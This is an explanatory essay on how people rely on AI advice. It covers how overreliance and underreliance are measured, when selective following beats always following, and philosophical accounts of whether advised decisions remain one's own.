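# Reliance on AI advice: its effects on decision quality and user autonomy

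## What it means to rely on AI advice

Reliance on AI advice means letting a recommendation from an AI system change or settle one's decision. The system might be a chatbot that answers a question about a pension, a program that scores loan applications for a bank officer, or a feature in a trading app that suggests what to buy. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people respond to such recommendations, and much of the vocabulary they use comes from research in the 1990s on pilots and cockpit automation.

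In nearly every case, a person faces a choice, may form a first view of it, and receives an AI recommendation, which they then accept, alter, reject or ignore. Laboratory researchers call their version of this the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who decides. As *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes it, people make a judgement under uncertainty, receive advice, and then make a second judgement, which may differ from the first. Outside the laboratory, the first judgement is often missing, because nobody requires people to record their view before they ask for advice.

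An investor has 20,000 dollars in a savings account, and an AI tool in her banking app recommends moving all of it into a fund that holds shares in several hundred large companies. If she is a full follower, she moves all the money and follows the tool's later recommendations too. If she is a selective follower, she might move 8,000 dollars and keep the rest because her roof needs repair in the spring, and next month she might reject the tool's recommendation altogether. If she is a non-adopter, she has the same tool but doesn't use it.

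A person with any of these labels can still choose badly. A full follower does exactly as well as the tool, and a non-adopter does as well as she would have without it. A selective follower can do better than both if she turns down the right recommendations, but she can also do worse than both.

### Reliance, trust and the ways reliance goes wrong

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. The investor may trust the tool but never find the time to use it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because the deadline for a tax-free account is tonight and she has no other guidance. A survey of how far people trust chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how many people act on the chatbots' recommendations. Lee and See add that reliance often comes in degrees, as when the investor moves 8,000 dollars out of 20,000.

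Reliance also can't be observed when the person and the AI agree from the start. If the investor had already decided to buy the fund, her purchase doesn't show whether the tool influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about experiments generally. To observe reliance, researchers need cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Suppose the investor means to leave her money in savings and the tool recommends the fund. She overrelies if she switches to the fund when the recommendation is bad, and underrelies if she stays with savings when it is good.

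Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice when one's own judgement was right or could have been. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice in favour of one's own worse judgement. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count it as overreliance to hand a system a task one should have kept. They distinguish overreliance, which happens on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of using the system in place of one's own judgement and learning. An investor can become overdependent on a tool even if it has never given her a bad recommendation.

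Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See made this, rather than ever greater trust, a goal for designers. It depends on which recommendations a person follows as well as how many. Two investors may each follow half of a tool's recommendations, but one may pick the good half and the other the bad half. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad.

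Researchers still disagree about how to classify some cases of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes in use. Suppose an investor already wants to buy a bad fund, an AI tool recommends it, and she buys it. The traditional scheme counts this as overreliance, but a scheme from 2023 excludes the case because the advice may not have influenced her. Experiments that use different schemes can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

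The remaining terms describe tendencies that researchers look for across many people or many decisions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from work on flight automation that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did with NASA. Skitka, in *Automation*, distinguishes two errors it can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. The investor would make one if the tool sent no alert when her fund tripled its fee, so she missed the change. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. She would make one if she bought on the tool's recommendation with a fact sheet in front of her that contradicted it.

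Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their example, a driver who picks a bad route and arrives twenty minutes late will probably shrug it off, but may stop using satellite navigation if it picks the same route. Their argument was about how people react after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cited it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

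Logg and colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The two tendencies can coexist, since someone can prefer a computer's estimate to a stranger's, prefer her own to either, and still stop relying on the computer the first time she sees it make a mistake.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

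So far, the AI has made proposals and the investor has decided whether to accept them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three other arrangements in a bargaining game, using the same language model in each.

An adviser makes the first proposal and gives a reason, and the person accepts or revises it. A coach comments on the person's own proposal. For example, an investor writes that she plans to put 10,000 dollars into a technology fund, the coach replies that most of her pension is already in technology shares, and she changes the plan or keeps it. A delegate acts in the person's place. It moves the investor's money itself, and in Zhu and colleagues' version the person can read its reasons but can't veto or change what it does.

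The person makes the final decision when the AI is an adviser or a coach, but an AI delegate makes that decision itself. The investor decides only whether to switch the delegate on and perhaps, later, whether to switch it off.

Zhu and colleagues took the idea from research on levels of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank began in 1978 with a scale from full human control to full machine control. They also match each role to current products. A commercial chatbot in its ordinary mode is an adviser. The study modes in ChatGPT and Gemini, which ask the user to reason first, are coaches, and agents that book, buy or write files without asking at each step are delegates. Some products offer more than one role. A coding assistant, for example, may have one setting in which it asks before every edit and another in which it edits straight away.

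A person can have the final say over a decision without exercising it. An investor who accepts every AI recommendation within two seconds has an adviser in name only, and her account will look the same as if she had delegated the decisions. She could still have refused, and whether that unused power is enough to make the decisions hers is one of the harder questions in this subject.

### Decision quality and outcome

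Suppose the fund has a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 percent over the year and a 30 percent chance of losing 5 percent, while the savings account pays a certain 2 percent. An investor who puts 20,000 dollars into the fund would gain 1,100 dollars on average, compared with 400 dollars from savings. If she can afford a bad year, buying the fund is a good decision, even though she has a 30 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars.

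Decision quality means how good a choice was given what could be known when the person made it, regardless of how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying "A decision is therefore a bet", and we judge a bet by its odds and stakes. In one of the paper's mostly medical examples, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him out of work he enjoys. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Whether the man then lives or dies doesn't change how good that decision was. Someone who knows everything the physician knew but judges the decision by its outcome commits what Baron and Hershey call outcome bias.

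Whether an investment is a good choice depends on the investor's needs as well as the odds. The same fund at the same odds may be a poor choice for someone who needs the whole 20,000 dollars for a house deposit in a year, even if the market then rises.

Baron and Hershey allow two uses of outcomes in judging decisions. When an observer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first hint of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, much as they can estimate how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. One losing month therefore provides little evidence about the investor's tool compared with several years of recommendations. But shares bought in the same month will mostly rise or fall together, so fifty recommendations to buy that month are much weaker evidence than fifty separate draws from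 a deck.

It is simple to say whether advice is wrong in arithmetic, but not in lending or investing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If researchers grade reliance by results, a loan officer who followed the AI relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI in cases where one should expect it to do better than the person would.

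That expectation can rest on the AI's past record alone, or on features of the particular case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The investor does something similar if she accepts the tool's choice of funds but overrules it on how much cash to keep, because she knows about the roof, which the tool's recommendation doesn't account for. On this view, a recommendation is wrong if it was a bad bet for her at the time, regardless of how the fund later performed.

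### Does following help, and whose decision is it?

Researchers study whether people make better decisions when they follow AI advice than they would without it, and whether those decisions are still their own. The second question is about autonomy, which means deciding for oneself, with real control over the choice, for reasons one understands and values one endorses. Philosophers disagree about how much control, understanding and endorsement autonomy requires.

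Reliance on AI advice can affect decision quality and user autonomy differently. An investor who follows a good tool without reading its reasons may end up with a better portfolio than she could have built herself, but she may be unable to explain why she owns it or recognise when she should sell. An investor who picks shares without the tool, for reasons she can state and stands by, has made her own decision, though it may well be a bad one. Improving the tool strengthens the case for following its advice but doesn't improve the first investor's understanding of her own choices.

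*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer to check it against, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job to care for a parent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance on such advice is harder to detect and may matter more, because uncritical agreement can shape a person's identity and autonomy. Investment advice can only partly be checked. Arithmetic can show which of two similar funds charges less, but not how much worry a higher return is worth or whether to own shares in arms makers.

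### What different studies can show

Researchers can see overreliance most clearly in tasks with a known answer. They record a participant's first judgement, show advice that is sometimes wrong, and record the final judgement. This approach limits realism, though. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

When researchers randomly assign people different recommendations, any systematic difference in their final choices must come from the advice. This shows that the advice influenced people, but to judge whether that influence was good, researchers also need to know which recommendation was better.

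Experiments in which people decide for themselves whether to use the AI are closer to ordinary life, but their results are harder to interpret. People who followed the AI's advice may already have differed in skill, patience or wealth from those who didn't use it, so a gap between their results doesn't show that following the advice caused it. One remedy is to compare everyone who had access to the AI, whether or not they used it, with people who had none. Zhu and colleagues did this, but they took their no-AI group from an earlier experiment with the same game rather than assigning people to it at random. Such a comparison measures the effect of offering the tool, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of using it.

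Records from banks and trading platforms cover decisions made with real money over longer periods, but they usually don't include the person's judgement before seeing the advice, which could be compared with the final decision. Chatbot conversation records show what people asked, including requests to be told what to do, and how the AI replied, but they seldom show what the person did next.

Autonomy is hard to observe. Random assignment can show that advice changed a choice, but not that it reduced autonomy, because a person persuaded by good reasons is still choosing autonomously. To tell persuasion from deference, researchers have to look at whether people read the reasons, could have refused the advice, and can explain the choice afterwards. They can also ask people whether they felt in charge, but an investor who tapped "accept" in two seconds, with little time to consider the reasons,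 may sincerely say yes.

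## How reliance is measured and when selective following pays

Some measures of reliance show only how much advice changed people's decisions. Others also show whether the change was wise, but they require a right answer or some other standard for a good decision.

### How far people move towards the advice

Suppose an investor and her AI tool each sort 100 funds into "buy" and "don't buy". She writes down her own view of each fund, sees the tool's recommendation and then decides. The agreement fraction is the share of her final decisions that match the recommendations:

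agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

If 85 match, her agreement fraction is 85 percent. That sounds like heavy reliance, but she may have agreed with the tool about 70 of the funds before she saw what it recommended. The switch fraction leaves out that initial overlap:

switch fraction = first decisions that the person changes after seeing the advice ÷ all decisions

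If an investor reviews 100 funds and switches to an AI tool's advice on 15 of them, her switch fraction is 15 percent. Guo and colleagues divide only by the number of initial disagreements, because a person who already agrees with the AI has nothing to switch to. If the investor initially disagreed with the tool about 30 funds, their measure gives 50 percent.

For estimates on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

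weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the investor expects a company to sell $100 million of goods next year, the tool forecasts $140 million, and she settles on $120 million, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the advice is 140 million and she moves from 139 million to 142 million, the weight is 3, though she barely moved. Researchers therefore drop the close cases, cap the ratio at 1, or fit a single weight to all the estimates together. The choice can change the result considerably. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a human expert's forecasts had a weight of 0.55 by the fitted method, but 0.44 when calculated from individual ratios with small gaps dropped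 and extreme values capped.

Pass-through measures influence when researchers randomly assign people one of two recommendations. Say half of a group of savers get advice to hold 80 percent of their pension in shares, and the other half get advice to hold 30 percent. If the two halves end up holding 55 and 35 percent on average, then

pass-through = (55 − 35) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.4

If each saver would give the same weight to either recommendation, pass-through equals their average weight of advice. But pass-through can be measured without knowing anyone's first view, and savers who would have bought more shares anyway don't distort it, because random assignment spreads them evenly across both groups. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to portfolios of eleven products. It placed each person's portfolio at the nearest point on a line from a conservative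 recommendation, at 0, to an aggressive one, at 1. Pass-through was about 37 percent.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier than measuring how often they follow it, but their answers are a rough guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed the AI, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that behaviour.

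### Whether people follow the right advice

A person could score the same on all these measures by following good advice or bad. For questions with a right answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that separate the cases. They call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, or r and s for short:

r = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the AI is right and the person starts out wrong

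s = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases in which the AI is wrong and the person starts out right

Someone who follows every recommendation has an r of 1 and an s of 0, someone who follows none has an r of 0 and an s of 1, and someone who follows only the correct ones has 1 on both. Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI.

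Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw a computer program's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. The program was usually right on 86 percent of reviews, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the verdict, r was 0.30 and s was 0.72. Among those who also saw the words that had influenced the verdict, r was 0.39 and s was 0.69.

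In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who saw no explanations switched in 30 percent of the cases where switching would have helped and in 28 percent of the cases where it would have hurt. Switching at random three times in ten would have produced nearly the same figures. The researchers took the high s as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates together suggest otherwise, because s also rises when people are simply reluctant to change their answers.

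Adding r and s gives a quick check of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. If they can't, the sum will be about 1 however often they switch, so only a sum clearly above 1 is evidence of discernment. The sum was 1.02 without explanations and 1.08 with them.

Researchers who report both rates can also see when a design improves one at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher r than explanations that listed features, but a lower s than no explanation at all. A single score can make such a change look like an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them, a difference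 well within chance. There was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

### When selection beats always following

Suppose each of the investor's 100 funds is either a good buy for her or not, given what could be known at the time. She is right about 70 and the tool is right about 80. Both are right about 60, only the tool is right about 20, only she is right about 10, and neither is right about the last 10.

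If she never follows the tool, she scores 70. If she always follows it, she scores 80. A perfect selector would take the right side in every disagreement and score 90. The last 10 funds are lost in any case, because on a two-way choice two wrong answers are the same answer, and the tool's agreement gives her no reason to reconsider. Her actual score as a selective follower is

60 + 20r + 10s

if she keeps the 60 answers that both got right. This beats always following only if 60 + 20r + 10s is more than 80, or

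10s > 20(1 − r)

The left side is the number of funds she saves by rejecting bad advice, and the right side is the number she spoils by rejecting good advice. If her r is 0.6 and her s is 0.7, she accepts most good advice and rejects most bad advice. She then saves 7 funds, spoils 8 and scores 79, slightly less than if she had always followed the tool. With the rates that Schemmer and colleagues measured for advice given without explanations, she would score about 73.

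Dividing both sides of the condition by 10(1 − r) shows why this is hard. The tool is right in twice as many of their disagreements as she is, so her rate of holding firm when she is right must be more than double her rate when the tool is right. With an r of 0.6 and an s of 0.7, she holds firm 70 percent of the time when she is right and 40 percent of the time when the tool is right. The ratio is 1.75, slightly below the threshold of 2.

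Now give her a better tool, one that is right about 95 of the 100 funds.

| | Tool right about 80 | Tool right about 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 27 |
| Only the investor right | 10 | 2 |
| Neither right | 10 | 3 |
| Score if she never follows | 70 | 70 |
| Score if she always follows | 80 | 95 |
| Score with perfect selection | 90 | 97 |
| Score with real selection | 60 + 20r + 10s | 68 + 27r + 2s |

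With the better tool, overruling it can correct at most 2 funds but can introduce errors on up to 27, so selective following now beats always following the tool only if 2s is more than 27(1 − r). Even if she never gives up a right answer (s = 1), her r must exceed about 0.93. With her old rates of 0.6 and 0.7, she would score about 86, nine points below the tool alone.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove general versions of this for two-option decisions. If the AI does better than chance, a person who can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones can't expect to beat it, however often she follows it. Even a person who can tell them apart can beat it only if she follows more than a minimum share of its recommendations, counting those she agreed with anyway. That minimum is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100 percentage points, which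 is 60 percent for a tool that is right 80 percent of the time and 90 percent for one that is right 95 percent.

The arithmetic treats every fund as equally important, so it doesn't mean people should stop overruling good tools. Suppose a mistake costs 100 dollars on most funds but 5,000 dollars on the two that only the investor gets right, perhaps because she knows she will need that money in the spring. With the better tool and her old rates of rejecting advice, she would lose about 1,080 dollars by rejecting good advice and save 7,000 by rejecting bad advice.

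She can also overrule the tool sparingly, following it by default and refusing only when she has a specific reason. She might then catch just 3 of the weaker tool's 10 avoidable mistakes but never reject good advice. Her score would be 83, higher than if she always followed the tool, even though an s of 0.3 looks like severe overreliance.

Following AI advice selectively helps only when people can recognise the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones. If all of an AI's errors are random, a person should always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. People also need a fairly accurate idea of their own ability. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little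 on the AI.

### The best weight for a numerical estimate

With numerical estimates the investor doesn't have to choose between her own answer and the tool's, since she can settle somewhere in between. Suppose that neither she nor the tool tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. Write H for the variance of her errors, which is the average of their squares, and A for the variance of the tool's. If she gives the tool's estimate a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

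(1 − w)²H + w²A

Calculus gives the value of w at which this is smallest:

best w = H ÷ (H + A)

If a forecaster's typical error in predicting a company's sales is 10 million dollars and the tool's is 5 million, squaring these errors gives H = 100 and A = 25. The best weight on the tool's forecast is then 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and the blend's typical error is about 4.5 million dollars, smaller than either alone. Including the noisier forecast helps because its errors partly cancel the other's.

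But a blend with the wrong weight can be worse than the tool alone. At a weight of 0.5, which may feel like a fair compromise, the typical error is 5.6 million dollars. With these numbers, blending helps only if the tool's weight is above 0.6. If the tool's typical error falls to 2 million, the best weight rises to 0.96, and any weight below 0.92 is worse than using the tool's estimate alone. Even the best blend then reduces the typical error by only about 40,000 dollars. As with the funds, a better tool reduces the possible gain from blending and narrows the range of weights that achieve any gain.

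The formula also fails if the investor and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both read the same optimistic company report. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the tool in the original example rises from 0.8 to 1, so her own estimate adds nothing. If she still uses 0.8, she does slightly worse than the tool alone. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI assistance improves or impairs decisions.

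The weight people give to advice should also change from case to case, and they change it too little. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. The participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a roughly constant weight, whether or not they knew anything extra, and this raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

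Suppose the tool forecasts sales of 140 million dollars for each of two companies, and the investor's own estimate for each is 90 million. She knows that a strike at the first company will reduce sales by 60 million, which the tool's forecast leaves out, so she should forecast about 80 million. She has no extra information about the second company, so she should stay close to 140 million. If she instead averages the tool's forecast and her own for each company, she forecasts 115 million for both, relying on the tool too much for the first and too little for the second.

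Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. Showing people which information the algorithm used helped them see what it was missing and cut prediction error by 25 percent. Steering people away from averaging, so that they started from the algorithm's prediction and adjusted it only for their private information, cut error by 34 percent. The second remedy applies the principle of overruling a tool only for a specific reason to numerical predictions.

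### Following too much and following the wrong advice

Counting mistakes can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an investor with the weaker tool has an r of 0.9 and an s of 0.1. She scores 79, less than if she had followed the tool every time, which suggests underreliance. Yet 9 of her 11 mistakes in disagreements come from accepting bad advice, which suggests overreliance. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments.

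To separate the cost of following too much or too little from the cost of following the wrong advice, they start with two reference scores. The baseline is the better of always following and never following, which is 80 in the example. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision maker who sees the same information as the person and makes the best use of it in every case. For simplicity, suppose that the information is good enough to settle every disagreement, so the benchmark is 90. The most that selection can add is then 10 points. Guo and colleagues next ask what the ideal decision maker would score if she had to side with the AI as often as the real person did, and use that score to split the shortfall in two:

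reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's rate of following) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at that rate − the person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Take two investors, Ana and Ben, who each disagree with the tool about 30 funds. Ana sides with it 20 times, which is the ideal number, but the tool is wrong in 6 of those cases. She scores 78, with a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1.2. Ben follows it too often, 26 times, and 7 of those recommendations are wrong. He scores 82, and the best possible score for someone who follows it 26 times is 84. His reliance loss is 0.6 and his discrimination loss is 0.2. Ana needs help recognising bad advice, and a warning to trust the tool less would not help her. Ben might benefit from learning how often the tool is wrong.

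Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision maker gained little from their opinions. Such an experiment can hardly show whether people can improve on an AI.

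The benchmark is difficult to estimate. When every case is a different text, nobody can know how often an AI would be right about identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, which in effect assumes the ideal decision maker knows the answers, and a lower limit, which they get by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which counts some unavoidable mistakes as failures of discrimination. They report that their conclusions also held with the grouped cases.

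### What the measures miss

Advice that confirms a person's first view can still affect what she does, though neither r nor s measures this effect. If the investor already likes a fund and the tool recommends it, she may stop researching before she finds a hidden fee that would have changed her mind.

Most experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, so that researchers can see who switches. Answering first can itself change what people do. He and colleagues recount that earlier experiments used this step as a cognitive forcing technique, and that it reduced overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their first answer. These experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow a chatbot when they ask it before thinking about the question. Researchers can avoid the problem by showing the advice along with the question, but then they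 can't calculate r and s.

Trading results are a poor substitute for right answers because luck affects them so much. Suppose that following a tool raises an investor's expected return by 2 percentage points a year, and that the yearly gap between her return and that of a similar investor without the tool has a standard deviation of 10 points. It would take about 100 independent yearly comparisons for the average advantage to reach two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. A hundred investors who follow the same tool in the same year wouldn't provide those comparisons, because their results aren't independent.

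Researchers can instead judge a portfolio by its expected return and risk at the time the person chose it, but then the result depends on their assumptions. Choi and colleagues compared portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe product, divided by volatility. They assumed that the products' returns were uncorrelated, which gave their conservative recommendation a better ratio than their aggressive one. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of products, the aggressive recommendation has the better ratio.

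Ibrahim and colleagues note that chatbot answers can be partly right, so a person who accepts a plan with four sound steps and one bad one has relied both well and badly. When a choice has no right answer, researchers can measure how far advice moved people, but not r or s.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to count failures outside the laboratory. They had three language models read 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and labelled a case as overreliance when all three agreed that people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The number of these cases grew as AI spread, and they remained a sizeable share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. But the database contains only failures that somebody reported, so it can't show how often people rely on AI without checking and come to no harm.

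Experimenters don't agree on a standard set of measures either. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can't show how people relied on the AI. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used r, nine used s, eight used agreement fractions and eight used switch fractions. The table below applies these measures, including the rival definitions of overreliance, to the investor who uses the weaker tool and has an r of 0.6 and an s of 0.7.

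| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 79 of 100 | 79% |
| Agreement fraction | 85 of 100 | 85% |
| Switches, out of all decisions | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Switches, out of initial disagreements | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Overreliance, out of all wrong advice | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Overreliance, only where she was right at first | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Underreliance, out of all right advice | 8 of 80 | 10% |
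| Underreliance, only where she was wrong at first | 8 of 20 | 40% |

The traditional scheme, which includes the 10 funds that the investor would have got wrong by herself, gives 65 percent overreliance and 10 percent underreliance, so a researcher would conclude that she trusts the tool too much. Schemmer and colleagues' method gives 30 and 40 percent, which suggests that her main problem is rejecting good advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional scheme and another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' method.

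## When a decision made with advice is still one's own

Suppose two investors each accept the same 85 of a tool's 100 recommendations and reject the same 15. One has thought about when the tool is worth following, while the other taps whichever button dismisses the notification. The agreement fraction, r and s may be identical for both, but only the first investor seems to be making her own decisions.

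Philosophers have no agreed test for whether a decision is a person's own. Brainwashing and addiction are their standard examples of lost autonomy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they disagree about why these influences stop people from governing themselves. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs and values are really hers, and agency, which means that she can effectively act on them. Autonomy can also vary from one part of life to another, so an investor may direct her own career but leave her pension to an app.

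### Endorsing one's motives

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy a fund. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular first-order desire to drive one's action. Frankfurt imagines three addicts who can't resist a drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he couldn't have resisted it.

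People who always follow an AI tool's advice can differ in the same way. One investor has resolved to do her own research but gives in and taps "accept" every evening. Another has never considered whether she wants to handle her money like this. A third has considered it and is glad to leave the choice of funds to the tool. On Frankfurt's account, the third investor's decisions are her own. She can accept a recommendation in two seconds and still be autonomous, because Frankfurt allows that people can act without forethought on the motives they want to be moved by.

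Rejecting advice does not guarantee that a decision is one's own. Someone who follows advice selectively and wants to invest for the long term, but turns down share funds whenever the news frightens her, is acting on a motive she would rather not have. Someone who doesn't use the tool at all may have decided to manage without it, or may have meant for months to try it and never got round to it.

Frankfurt's account does not rule out manipulation as the reason a person endorses her motives. Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) therefore adds procedural constraints on how she comes to identify with them. In the version quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), the influences on that process must not make it "in some way alien to the individual". If an app spent months sending an investor exaggerated reports of her past mistakes, and she then gladly handed over her decisions, she would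 pass Frankfurt's test but fail Dworkin's.

### Responding to reasons

Other philosophers hold that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the thinking that produces them, would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does.

Suppose two full followers have accepted every recommendation for a year. The tool then recommends putting the money for next month's roof repair into a technology fund. One refuses and the other accepts. The one who refuses was responding to reasons all along, although until that day both had the same record. A selective follower who rejects funds because she dislikes their names is less responsive to reasons than a full follower who would have refused a bad enough recommendation. So are the forecasters in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues who gave an algorithm much the same weight whether or not they knew something it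 didn't. A non-adopter is also unresponsive to reasons if no evidence about the tool could change her mind.

These philosophers disagree about whether a decision based on false information is one's own. Suppose an investor approves a "protected" product because she believes she can't lose money on it, but the protection ends if the issuer goes bankrupt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sense in which she hasn't authorised what she is doing, because she approved it under a mistaken description. On a rival account, self-government requires only that she can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs, even if some are false. The dispute is particularly relevant to chatbot advice, because the chatbot may have supplied the false belief.

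### Having options and being free to refuse

Joseph Raz's account of autonomy covers the case of a person who endorses her motives and reasons well but has nothing to choose between. Penner's summary in *Taking Raz Seriously* is that an autonomous life requires the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he can't lead his life on his own terms because only trivial choices remain. Wall also imagines someone who deliberates over several options, picks the best, and then learns that it was the only one available. Her decision lacked something even though she got what she wanted.

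Software can easily remove options. In an experiment described in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants supervising a drone had six possible responses to an emergency. In three of the four conditions, the AI system greyed out the responses it didn't recommend so that participants couldn't select them. An investment app that did this with funds would limit both followers and selective followers, while a non-adopter who used another broker could still choose from the full list.

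People can also have an option on paper that is too risky to use. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted to them. A doctor who prescribes more than the system advises may be labelled an overprescriber, lose their licence and even face prosecution. The doctor formally makes the decision, but has little room to disagree with the system because of its role in law enforcement.

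However, adding options doesn't always increase autonomy. Wall points out that an enticing option can draw people away from plans they care about. A button for trading with borrowed money might do this to a cautious saver. If she asks the app to hide the button, she has more control even though she has fewer options.

An AI delegate is a harder case, because the investor decides once and the delegate then decides for years. Wall distinguishes a life in which someone keeps making her own decisions from a life she autonomously chose at the start, even if it leaves her little freedom. He adopts the first as his conception of an autonomous life, but adds that autonomous people can make binding commitments within limits. By that standard, a delegate the investor can switch off any month threatens her autonomy much less than a contract that locks in her savings until she retires.

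### Other people and self-trust

Relational accounts emphasise that people become and remain autonomous through their dealings with others. Baumann (2008) rejects self-sufficient independence as an ideal, so taking advice is not in itself a defect. On many of these accounts, autonomy depends on whether a person has enough self-respect and self-trust to form her own point of view. The philosopher Paul Benson describes a woman who comes to regard herself as incompetent because a doctor and a husband whom she trusts tell her so. She can still reason, and she may endorse the way she reached this view, but Benson denies that she is autonomous.

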